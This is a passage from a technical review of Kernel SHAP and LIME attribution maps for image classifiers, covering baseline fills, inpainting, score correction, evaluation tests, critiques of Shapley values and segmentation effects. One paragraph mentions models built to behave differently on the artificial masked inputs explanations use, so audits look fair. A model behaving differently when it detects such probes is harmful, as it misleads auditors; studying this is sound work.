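Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared 11 fills, including single colours, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels, on a ResNet50 and a vision transformer. They required a fill to remove information, measured by how far the class scores fell, and to keep the image similar to the network's training images, measured by the distance to the nearest familiar image in the network's internal features. None of the existing fills met both requirements, and those that removed more information also made the images less familiar.

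They also covered whole images with some of the fills and found that the network still predicted a class confidently for most of these, so a fill that looks blank to a person isn't necessarily neutral for the network. In Kernel SHAP, the network's output for a fully covered image is the base value. If an all-grey image scores highly for some class, there is less credit to divide among the regions of a real example of that class, and they may even get negative values.

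Even a neutral colour can leave a region's outline visible, and a flat grey patch in the shape of a banana is still some evidence of a banana. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight simple fills with LIME on InceptionV3: black, the superpixel's mean, the image's mean, the neighbours' mean and four kinds of median. In a photograph of a sticking plaster, LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important region with any of these fills. They found that LIME works poorly when the fill resembles the region or when the region's shape gives away its content.

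If all muted regions are filled with the same colour, their outlines are clearest when most of the image is visible, and they disappear as neighbouring muted regions merge. Filling each superpixel with its own mean colour preserves the outlines even when every region is muted.

### Deleting tokens instead of painting pixels

With a vision transformer, a program can avoid fills by deleting the muted squares' tokens. This works because each token includes its square's position and the later layers can process any number of tokens. Painting the squares black caused less bias in Jain and colleagues' transformer than in their ResNet, and deleting the tokens caused even less.

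Deleting tokens needs more than black-box access, and it doesn't work for convolutional networks.

Superpixels also don't line up with the grid of squares. Jain and colleagues deleted a token if any part of its square was muted. With 50 regions, the average size is about 32 by 32 pixels. A region of that shape has the area of four squares but can touch nine, so muting it can delete 2.25 times its area, including parts of regions that should be visible. Building the regions from whole squares avoids this. On a 224 by 224 image, blocks of two by two squares give 49 regions of equal size, though they no longer follow the edges of objects.

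If muting a region deletes its tokens, muting every region leaves a typical vision transformer with only its class token, an extra token that doesn't represent any part of the image. The base value is then the same for every photograph, which makes maps easier to compare. But the network has never been trained on such an input, so its output for nearly empty images may not be sensible.

Software may hide the choice of fill. In *Explaining a Vision Transformer*, an example from shapiq, a Python library for Shapley values, the regions are nine patches, and a wrapper around the network mutes them. A user who wants to report how they were muted has to check the wrapper's code.

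### Training the classifier on muted images

Jain and colleagues retrained their ResNet on muted images so that such images would resemble its training data. This took about 20 hours on four V100 graphics processors. Retraining also produced a different network, and a map of that network may not explain the one in use. Training with masks is therefore more practical for someone still building a classifier than for someone auditing a finished one.

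Filling hidden regions with the mean colour during training need not reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *X-SHIELD*, Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera (2025) trained two EfficientNet networks on seven datasets while covering some of the 64 squares in each image with the image's mean colour. They covered the squares that mattered least to the network and added a penalty if this changed the output. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in 13 of 14 comparisons. On ImageNet it rose from 75.66% to 76.09% for one network and from 78.87% to 79.89% for the other. For most datasets, the reported accuracy comes from the best of several settings, so the results may slightly overstate the gain.

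The ImageNet runs hid only 3% of each image. This doesn't prepare a network for Kernel SHAP, which also needs outputs for images with one region visible or none. Even Jain and colleagues' training, with half of each image missing, leaves out the most heavily muted images. Training for Kernel SHAP should probably include images with every possible number of visible regions and use the same fill as the explanation, although none of these studies tested that.

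### Generating plausible content

Inpainting replaces a muted region with content that a model generates from the surroundings. This comes closer to the conditional expectation because the content depends on what is visible. But the expectation averages over all possible completions, and a single inpainted image is only one of them.

Lindl and colleagues added an inpainting network called LaMa to LIME and compared it with LIME's default and with DeepFill, an older inpainting network. They checked realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's internal features for real and altered images. Lower is better:

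| Fill | Distance from real images | Agreement between repeated runs | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superpixel's own mean | 30.5 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| DeepFill | 56.5 | 0.72 | 9.0 |
| LaMa | 6.7 | 0.85 | 12.4 |

The agreement column shows how consistently ten runs ranked the ten most important regions, where 1 means identical rankings. For that column and the times, the two inpainting networks also replaced a five-pixel border around each region. LaMa's images were by far the most realistic, but DeepFill's were less realistic than flat patches of colour, so generated content isn't always an improvement.

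A realistic fill can also restore the object it was meant to hide. In a photograph of rose hips, the superpixel boundaries left thin traces of the fruit outside the muted area. LaMa redrew the rose hips from those traces, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. Widening the muted area by eight pixels removed the traces.

Lindl and colleagues then scored the maps of 100 images by cropping each image to its highlighted area and comparing the crop's size with the classifier's confidence in it. A three-pixel border with LaMa gave the best average, with a ratio of area to confidence about 17% lower than with standard LIME. The gain is modest, because the scores varied far more from image to image.

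Widening the muted area means that muting one region also hides the edges of its neighbours, so a region the mask lists as visible may be partly covered. The Shapley values are still well defined, but each one applies to a region together with its border.

Picard and colleagues point out a deeper problem, using the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If we mute the snow, the inpainting model draws more snow to match the winter scene. If we mute the dog, it may fill that gap with snow too, which adds to the evidence we are testing. Occluding one region at a time would then miss the snow's importance. Shapley values should recover some of it, because they also include masks that leave very little snow visible to copy, but this depends on what the inpainting model draws when almost nothing is visible.

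Nearly empty masks are much more common in Kernel SHAP than in LIME, whose masks usually leave about half the image as context. Kernel SHAP also needs a base value, the classifier's output with every region muted, and an inpainting model then has no surroundings to work from. One solution is to set the base value separately, for example as the classifier's average output over many ordinary photographs. Lindl and colleagues' results with LIME don't show how well inpainting would work for nearly empty masks.

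Picard and colleagues generate a fill differently, by optimising an image until the values entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, while keeping its mix of coarse and fine detail similar to that of natural images. The fill doesn't depend on the photograph, so one image serves for every explanation of that network. If those values all reached zero, the base value for each class score would be the constant that the last layer adds for that class. This fill balanced removing information and staying familiar better than the others they tested. However, it requires access to the network's gradients, and the optimisation may not find the best image. They evaluated the fill for scoring maps, not for making them with Kernel SHAP.

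### Correcting the scores afterwards

Missingness bias can also be reduced by correcting the class scores, without changing the network or the fill. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), a linear correction was enough. This takes far less computation than retraining, but some types of model may need a more complicated correction, and the method doesn't address other biases in the model or data.

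For Kernel SHAP on class scores, the effect of such a correction follows from the additivity of Shapley values. Suppose the corrected score for class $c$ is

$$z'_c = \sum_k W_{ck}\, z_k + b_c,$$

and the same correction applies to every masked image. Then region $i$'s corrected value is

$$\phi'_{i,c} = \sum_k W_{ck}\, \phi_{i,k}.$$

The constant $b_c$ cancels, and the new map is a weighted sum of the original class maps. Since one set of masked images provides the scores for every class, the correction needs no more classifier runs. This shortcut doesn't work for probabilities. The new map explains the corrected classifier, whose score for the untouched photograph may differ from the original classifier's.

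### Comparing fills on one image

The simplest safeguard is to repeat the map with more than one fill. Three fills take about three times as many model evaluations as one. Using the same masks for every fill should reduce the chance that a difference between the maps is only sampling error.

The choice of fills should suit the photograph, with at least one light fill for a dark object and no reliance on the superpixels' own mean colours for a scene with large flat areas. Black, the image's mean colour and a blur make a reasonable set because they fail in different ways. Each map should come with its base value, since every region can look unimportant when the total credit is small.

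The maps can also be averaged. Because Shapley values are additive, the average of three exact maps equals the map for a value function that averages the classifier's output over the three fills. But the average can hide disagreement between fills. If a region's values are +0.10, +0.08 and −0.12, their average is +0.02, which looks like a weak effect even though the region has a clear effect whose direction depends on the fill.

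## How can an attribution map be checked?

A Kernel SHAP map can be wrong because the code draws values on the wrong regions, the sample of masks is too small, or the classifier reacts oddly to the fill. A map can also be correct but irrelevant to the reader's question. These problems require different tests. Adding up the values detects almost none of them, because the regression forces the total to be correct. Sarpong and Commey call this check trivial for any method that guarantees the correct total.

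### Agreement between repeated runs

Running the method again with different random masks shows how much the map depends on the sample. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the regions in two runs. If $d_i$ is the difference between region $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties among the $n$ regions, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. With five regions, swapping the top two gives 0.9, and so does swapping the bottom two, although the second swap rarely matters. In a map with 50 regions, most of them with almost no credit, noise among the minor regions can lower the correlation even when the top five stay the same. It helps to also report how many of the top regions the runs share.

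This test measures only sampling noise. A numbering fault or a bad fill produces the same misleading map every time, so the map can still score close to 1.

### How well the values predict the outputs

R-squared measures how much of the variation in the classifier's outputs the fitted sum accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \pi(|S|)\,[v(S)-g(z_S)]^2}{\sum_S \pi(|S|)\,[v(S)-\bar v]^2}.$$

Both sums run over the partial masks, and $\bar v$ is the weighted mean of their outputs. If the regions never interact, R-squared is 1. For the dog image with a face, a body and a collar, it is 0.80, even with exact Shapley values. A low R-squared means the regions interact, so a list of separate values leaves out much of the classifier's behaviour.

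A high R-squared can mislead when the sample is small. With 50 regions, the regression has 49 free coefficients and can usually fit 49 partial masks perfectly, whatever the classifier does. Measuring R-squared on masks that the regression did not use avoids this problem.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar test, Seg-Sensitivity-n. It mutes 100 random sets of $n$ segments and correlates the sum of each set's values with the resulting drop in output. For the dog image, the correlation is 0.90 with one segment muted and 0.97 with two. Doubling every value would not change either correlation, so the test can't detect an error of scale.

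In its basic form, infidelity takes scale into account because it averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual drops. But its result depends on which masks the test uses. If a map has the correct total and uses the same fill as the test, this difference equals the regression's error. If the test draws its masks from the Shapley kernel, exact Shapley values must therefore score best among maps with the correct total, but coin-flip masks favor a regression fitted to masks of that kind.

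### Insertion and deletion curves

A deletion curve tracks the output as regions are muted from the highest value to the lowest. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly, so a low average is better. An insertion curve starts with everything muted and reveals the regions in the same order, so a high average is better. For the dog image, four possible rankings give these results:

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Average | Outputs during insertion | Average |
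|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, body, collar | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Face, collar, body | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Body, face, collar | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Collar, body, face | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.40 |

The Shapley ranking, in the top row, does best on deletion and ties for best on insertion. Both tests use only the order of the superpixels, so a map that gave 0.79 to the face and almost nothing to the body and collar could get the same scores.

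The Shapley ranking doesn't always give the best insertion curve. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* describes a search that reveals, at each step, whichever patch raises the output most. With 4% of the patches visible, the classifier reached 90% accuracy using this search and 25% using the Shapley ranking. The search directly maximizes the output at each step, which is what an insertion curve measures, while the patches with the highest Shapley values may all carry the same evidence. The gap shows that Shapley values are a poor way to choose a small sufficient set of patches, but not that the values are wrong.

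Even a random ranking of pixels can do well on a masking test. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, masked pixels of ImageNet photographs and tracked VGG-16's performance. Performance fell faster when they masked pixels at random than when they followed the ranking from Grad-CAM, a method that builds a coarse map from a network's internal features. Scattered masked pixels probably disrupt the network more than a single covered patch does, whether or not they carry evidence for the class.

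### When the test shares the map's fill

Insertion and deletion also need a fill, and they tend to favour maps made with the same one. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, measured this on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50. Their method uses gradients to approximate Shapley values for the individual colour values of pixels. They made maps with five fills and scored each by deletion with all five. Lower is better:

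| Fill used for the map | Black test | White test | Grey test | Noise test | Blur test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | **0.011** | 0.183 | 0.128 | 0.055 | 0.160 |
| White | 0.172 | **0.011** | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.120 |
| Grey (dataset mean) | 0.090 | 0.070 | **0.014** | 0.013 | 0.035 |
| Noise | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.018 | **0.005** | 0.037 |
| Blur | 0.074 | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.017 | **0.016** |

In every column, the best map uses the test's own fill. Schut and colleagues did not test Kernel SHAP with superpixels, but it should show the same tendency, since its values also describe the effect of replacing the image with a particular fill. A deletion score with the map's own fill is still useful for comparing rankings under that fill, but it can't show that the fill was a good choice.

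The classifier's odd reactions to muted images also affect the test, which is why Jain and colleagues' top-k test could not separate good rankings from bad ones on their ResNet. Gevaert and colleagues limit the problem by stopping pixel deletion once 15% of the pixels are masked. They reject the option of retraining the classifier after each round of removal to adapt it to the fill, because the retrained network can rely on different evidence. The test would then measure what information the images contain, not what the original network used.

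### Overlap with a labelled object

If someone has outlined the object in a photograph, a program can compare the outline with the map. Intersection over union divides the area shared by the outline and the map's highest-scoring regions by the total area they cover. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline or a box around the object.

Both tests assume that the classifier uses the object. Researchers call a map plausible if it matches what people expect, and faithful if it matches what the classifier does. For the classifier that recognises huskies by the snow, a faithful map highlights the snow and fails the overlap test.

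Wang and Wang demonstrated this with a linear classifier of handwritten digits, whose workings are fully known. They changed the weights on the top-left pixel so that it added the same large amount to every class's score. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the pointing game score of the classifier's exact explanation fell from 100% to 0%.

The example also depends on which output the map explains. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the corner pixel affects a map of the score but not a map of the probability. We need to trust the map already before we can use its overlap with the labelled object to judge whether the classifier relies on that object.

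### Tests with a known answer

A network trained on artificial images with known clues won't necessarily use those clues. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes one such network, which reached 100% accuracy using only the objects near the edge of the image, although those in the centre were equally informative.

They therefore set the weights of other networks by hand. Their main network has 17 layers. It recognises a few fixed colours, counts the pixels of each and outputs the most common one, so the pixels that matter are known exactly. A method passes if its F1 score is at least 0.5. This score combines the share of the method's credit that falls on those pixels with the share of those pixels that it finds.

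LIME failed with one segmentation algorithm and passed with two others. One-region occlusion passed when the fill was the true background colour, a very dark grey (20 in each colour channel), but failed with pure black. The experiment is indirect evidence about Kernel SHAP, which also has settings for segmentation and fill colour.

Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check the tests. They ranked attribution methods by their true accuracy, ranked them again by each test, and calculated the rank correlation. Then they repeated this with a network that responds unpredictably to colours outside its design, as a trained network may respond to muted images:

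| Test | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Responds unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Insertion was almost useless with the unpredictable network and only moderately reliable with the other. Sensitivity-n, which checks the values over random groups of pixels, came closest to the true ranking with both networks. A test on a designed network can show that a method is bad, but a method that passes may still fail on trained networks, which are far less orderly.

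A simpler known-answer test for Kernel SHAP replaces the classifier with a function that returns 1 when three chosen regions are all visible and 0 otherwise. Each of the three should get 1/3, and every other region should get zero. This checks the region numbering and the sampling together. Three regions make a harder test than two because paired sampling already handles interactions between two regions exactly.

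Another common check is to replace the trained network's weights with random numbers and compute the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't be explaining the network. Sarpong and Commey describe this check as necessary but not sufficient. Kernel SHAP should pass easily because it uses only the network's outputs. The two maps may still look alike at a glance because they share region outlines, so the comparison should use the attribution values.

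### Objections to Shapley values themselves

Even an exact Shapley value may not measure what people mean by importance. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons.

Listing the same information twice can change the explanation even though the classifier's predictions stay the same. Suppose either of two features is enough to determine the prediction, so each gets half the credit. If we add an exact copy of the second feature, each of the three gets a third, so the second feature and its copy together get two thirds.

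Multiplication causes a different problem. If a model multiplies several independent features that average zero, they all get equal credit, even if one is a hundred times larger than another. Setting any of them to its average makes the product zero, so in that sense they are equally necessary. But equal credit doesn't help someone decide which feature to change.

Kumar and colleagues also stress that the classifier's behaviour on unrealistic inputs affects the values. Other researchers had exploited this by building models that discriminate illegally on real cases but behave differently on Kernel SHAP's artificial inputs, so that the explanations look fair. An image classifier could in principle detect muted regions and do the same, and no test based on muted images would reliably reveal it.

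Sarpong and Commey reply to the related complaint that values change with the reference point, which for images is the fill. They consider this correct behaviour, and a fault only when researchers hide their choice or present the result as the only possible one. This is a good answer for someone who wants to compare a photograph with a specific fill, but it doesn't help someone who wants a single measure of importance for every purpose.

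Some critics use a stricter, logic-based definition of relevance. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. It proves that, for functions of yes-or-no inputs, irrelevant features can rank above relevant ones. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that relevant features can get a Shapley value of zero.

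The logical definition of relevance and Shapley values can disagree even for an image with only two regions, A and B. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "dog" on every mask except the one that shows only B, where it outputs 0. Showing A guarantees "dog", so B is irrelevant by the logical definition. Yet B's Shapley value is −0.5, because revealing B on its own changes the output from 1 to 0. Both definitions are valid, but Shapley values are not a reliable way to find a minimal sufficient set.

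### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties that exact Shapley values have:

- It is complete, which is another name for efficiency: the values have the correct total.
- It is linear, in the sense that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would have if its function were the whole model.

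The user wants to know how the model responds to small changes in one feature, for example whether increasing it raises or lowers the output, and sees only the attribution. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the user correctly recognises each of two possible behaviours, taken for the worst model of each kind. The theorem says that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

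which is no better than ignoring the attribution and flipping a coin.

An example with one region shows why. Suppose the region's brightness is 0.6, the fill is black, and two classifiers both output 0.1 for black and 0.8 for the real region. The region's attribution is 0.7 for both classifiers, because it depends only on those two outputs. But one classifier's output may rise when the region gets slightly brighter while the other's falls, so the attribution doesn't determine the slope at 0.6. The general proof likewise keeps the local behaviour in question fixed and changes the model elsewhere until the attribution has any chosen value.

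The theorem requires that the feature vary continuously and that some of the reference inputs lie outside the range of small changes. The set of possible models must also include the bent versions, which is true of ordinary neural networks but not of linear models.

The guarantee is about the worst case, so attributions might still help with the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether SHAP could predict the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. On tabular data, SHAP was close to guessing, while gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On three sets of small images, all the methods were close to guessing. Those image tests treated single pixels as features and used SHAP's image masker instead of Kernel SHAP, so they provide little evidence about superpixels.

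Schut and colleagues respond that their own method is complete and linear yet had the lowest average deletion scores in their comparison, so a method with both properties can still succeed at some tasks, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Their main comparison is also weak evidence of general accuracy, because it used the same fill to make the maps and to test them.

A stronger reply is that Kernel SHAP measures the effect of large changes. Each mask entry is either 0 or 1, and muting a region replaces it with a specified fill rather than adjusting it slightly. The theorem as stated doesn't cover such replacements, but it does rule out reading a positive value as evidence that making a region slightly brighter, larger or sharper would raise the score.

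Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model on suitable inputs. Their guaranteed method can require many evaluations. For a watermark covering ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. Questions about one region often need far fewer. For example, one can test whether a classifier depends on a red collar by recolouring the collar and running the classifier again.

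### Why one number cannot show a joint effect

Three very different classifiers can give two regions the same Shapley values:

| Output depends on | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley value, each | Drop when either is muted | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions together | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | +1 |
| Either region | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Each region separately | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

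All three cases have a base value of 0 and the same map, although muting one region eliminates the first prediction and leaves the second unchanged. More sampling would not distinguish the cases, because Kernel SHAP divides each joint effect between the regions.

The interaction column does separate them. With everything else muted and the base value known, measuring the interaction between A and B takes three more evaluations: A alone, B alone and both together. A map with 50 regions has 1,225 pairs, but checking the pairs among the top five takes only 15 evaluations. The result can differ when the rest of the image is visible, so the check is worth repeating that way too.

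### Distracting context and the least core

Contextual distractors, which are regions that lower the classifier's score for the full photograph, can still have high Shapley values. In October 2026, Nagarajan and colleagues presented the least core as a complement to Shapley values for images with such distractors.

A coalition's shortfall is the rise in output it produces on its own minus its total credit. The least core consists of the credits that have the correct total and make the largest shortfall, $\varepsilon$, as small as possible. For the dog image, the smallest $\varepsilon$ is 0.15. The body must get 0.25, and the face and collar share the remaining 0.55, of which the face can get anything from 0.45 to 0.55. Producing a single map therefore requires an extra rule. The Shapley values, 0.50 for the face, 0.25 for the body and 0.05 for the collar, lie in the middle of the range.

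It limits distractors because one of the coalitions is the whole image without the distractor $D$. That coalition's shortfall can't exceed $\varepsilon$, so

$$\text{credit}(D) \le v(N) - v(N\setminus D) + \varepsilon.$$

For a distractor, the difference on the right is negative. Shapley values are not capped this way. If we treat $D$ as one region, its Shapley value exceeds its least-core credit by at least the Shapley value minus the occlusion drop minus $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is large, this bound does not guarantee that the Shapley value is larger than the least-core credit.

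For a test on natural photographs, the researchers divided ImageNet images into 49 patches, used a mean-colour fill and explained the class score. They selected regions that people had judged not to be part of the main object and that helped when the other visible patches gave a low score but hurt when they gave a high one. For comparison, they also chose regions at random locations:

| Network and regions | Average Shapley credit | Average least-core credit | Shapley credit higher |
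|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 354 distractors | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, comparison regions | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16, 108 distractors | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16, comparison regions | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire to an image that already showed much of the stove lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire still received 3.60 from Shapley values and 0.85 from the least core.

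These figures describe regions selected because their effect reverses, so they don't show how common the problem is. The least core also gave the distractors positive credit on average, and computing it exactly requires the classifier's output for every coalition of superpixels. A user with a Kernel SHAP map can test a suspicious region more directly, and with less computation, by hiding it and measuring how much the classifier's score drops.

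### Reporting the checks

Sarpong and Commey's survey of July 2026 proposes a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attribution maps. The checklist is based on the argument that every method defines importance through its assumptions, so a map means little without them. The survey groups these assumptions into five choices, three of which apply directly to Kernel SHAP: the value function, the reference that replaces missing content, and the distribution of masks. The other two, the path and the conservation rule, mainly concern methods that use a network's gradients or pass credit back through its layers.

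Sarpong and Commey also recommend using several tests and reporting where the results conflict, because a method that ranks first on one test can rank last on another. For Kernel SHAP, the report should give the settings for the map and for each test, including the fill used in each.

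## How does the segmentation change the result?

Changing the segmentation changes both the attribution map and what Kernel SHAP measures, because the method divides the prediction among whatever regions it receives. If one fixed colour fills every masked region, the segmentation doesn't affect the full output, the base value or the total credit. How that credit is divided can still change a great deal, even when the Shapley values are exact.

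### How merging regions moves credit

Take a classifier that outputs 1 when every piece of an object and one background region are visible, and 0 otherwise. These regions are interchangeable, so they get equal shares. If the segmentation cuts the object into $k$ pieces, the background's Shapley value is $1/(k+1)$:

| Pieces of the object | Background's share | Object's total share |
|---|---|---|
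| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 9% | 91% |

Every row uses the same photograph, classifier and fill. Someone checking whether the classifier relies too heavily on the background could report that the background gets half the credit or less than a tenth of it, and each figure would be correct for its segmentation. The table would be the same for a classifier that outputs 1 when at least one of the regions is visible.

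Segmentation affects LIME even more strongly. When the classifier requires all the regions, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for a wide kernel gives the background a coefficient of 1/2 if the object is one region and about 0.001 if it is split into ten.

The general rule follows from the way Shapley values treat interactions. An interaction among $t$ regions counts equally towards each of them, so any $k$ of them together get $k/t$ of it. If we merge those $k$ regions into one, the interaction has only $t-k+1$ members left, and the merged region gets $1/(t-k+1)$. The joint share falls by

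$$\frac{k}{t} - \frac{1}{t-k+1} = \frac{(k-1)(t-k)}{t\,(t-k+1)}.$$

Merging doesn't change the regions' joint share of an interaction when only one of them takes part in it ($k=1$) or when they are its only members ($k=t$). When $2 \le k < t$, merging lowers their joint share and raises the share of every other member.

An interaction between two regions always falls under one of the two exceptions. The dog image with a face, a body and a collar has only pairwise interactions, so merging the face (0.50) and the body (0.25) gives a region worth exactly 0.75 and leaves the collar at 0.05. But Fumagalli and colleagues' tests on image patches suggest that larger groups interact strongly in real networks, so adding up the values of a fine map will not usually give the correct coarse map.

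The effect of muting a fixed set of pixels doesn't depend on the segmentation, so it is the better measure for a question about one area. In the example above, muting the background lowers the output from 1 to 0 however finely the segmentation divides the object.

### Large regions or small ones

A large region can hide opposite effects. If it contains a dog's ear worth +0.10 and a patch of snow worth −0.10, and the two don't interact, its value is zero and the map shows neither. Small regions separate the ear from the snow but also split the ear into pieces. The same tradeoff appears in methods that search for a small set of decisive regions. According to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, fine regions can fragment the evidence, while coarse groups can combine object parts with background.

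Small regions also make sampling noise more of a problem. Suppose an object covers a quarter of the image and its pieces share a credit of 0.4 equally. With 1,000 masks and a typical misfit of 0.1, the rough formula for the standard error gives:

| Regions in the image | Pieces of the object | Value of each piece | Standard error | Value divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 0.133 | 0.008 | 17 |
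| 48 | 12 | 0.033 | 0.009 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.7 |

With 200 regions, a single run can't reliably distinguish a piece of the object from an irrelevant region, although the 50 pieces may still stand out as a group.

Hiding a single piece also has less effect, because one of 200 regions covers only about 0.5% of the image and its neighbours often carry the same evidence. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) notes that adjacent superpixels are highly correlated, which makes the choice of region size important. Measuring the whole object's contribution requires masks that hide all its pieces at once. LIME hides each piece with probability one half, so it hides all 12 pieces of an object in only one of 4,096 masks on average. Kernel SHAP does so far more often, but mostly in images where nearly everything else is hidden as well.

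### Scanned documents

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how much LIME's results depend on the segmentation of a scanned page. They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. They then explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confused.

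The researchers compared Quickshift and SLIC superpixels with plain grids and with text boxes, the rectangles that text-recognition software draws around printed text. They also combined the text boxes with a grid over the rest of the page. Each run used between 100 and 8,000 random masks, which kept or blacked out each region with equal probability, and a regression without a penalty.

| Regions | Rank correlation between runs | R-squared | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
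|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
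| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

(The paper's discussion gives the 4 × 4 grid a deletion score of 0.389, but its table has 0.126.)

Telnoff and colleagues conclude that regions should follow the structure of the document, but the number of regions may matter more for stability. The most stable maps came from the 4 × 4 grid, which ignores the text. Adding ever finer grids to the same text boxes lowered the rank correlation from 0.88 to 0.62, below the figure for SLIC. They also found that stability fell as the number of regions grew and that finer segmentations needed more masks to converge. Because they did not match the number of regions across methods, the experiment can't separate the benefit of following the text from the benefit of having fewer regions.

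The last column helps interpret the insertion and deletion scores. A random ranking should score about the same on both tests, because both show the classifier random sets of regions. Quickshift's gap is almost zero, and both of its scores are very low, so the network seems to have no longer made its original prediction for nearly every partly blackened page, whatever the order of the regions.

Using only text boxes as regions gives the largest gap, but the test may also be easier. The rest of the page belongs to no region, so it presumably stays visible even when every text box is black. Making the rest of the page another region cut the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179 and made the gap negative, which is worse than a random ranking would do. This segmentation still had the highest R-squared in the table and a rank correlation of 0.88, so coefficients can be stable and fit the outputs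 comparatively well but rank the regions badly.

The text boxes did help expose a shortcut. Many RVL-CDIP pages carry an identification code that reveals their category, and earlier researchers had found that networks rely on it for a quarter to a half of their predictions. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages, and LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15 of them. On those 15 pages, LIME with SLIC ranked the code among the top five regions only five times. On the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39, and its worst was 71.

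Telnoff and colleagues blame coarse superpixels that merge the small code with the paper around it. But muting such a superpixel still removes the code, so merging alone should not erase its effect. Another possible cause is that a superpixel boundary splits the code, and LIME's coefficients for the fragments are then too small to distinguish from noise. The comparison is also biased towards text boxes, because it covers only pages where the text-box map had already ranked the code first.

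This experiment tested only LIME. Kernel SHAP should also become less stable as regions get smaller, but its scores may differ from those in the table.

### Comparisons of segmentation algorithms

An early comparison, by Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, used microscope images of blood cells infected with malaria. Each image contained a single visible sign of infection, which people had marked by hand. For 85 cells that a ResNet50 classified correctly, the researchers measured the overlap between LIME's top region and the marked area, where 1 is a perfect match:

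| Algorithm | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact Watershed | 0.98 |

Compact Watershed grows regions outwards from evenly spread markers and keeps them similar in size. Schallner and colleagues tuned the algorithms to maximise the overlap, which measures agreement with people rather than with the network. Tuning improved Quickshift's overlap by 0.37, more than the gap between the best and worst of the four tuned algorithms. The researchers warn that the ranking may not hold elsewhere and that Felzenszwalb's uneven regions might suit large, irregular features better.

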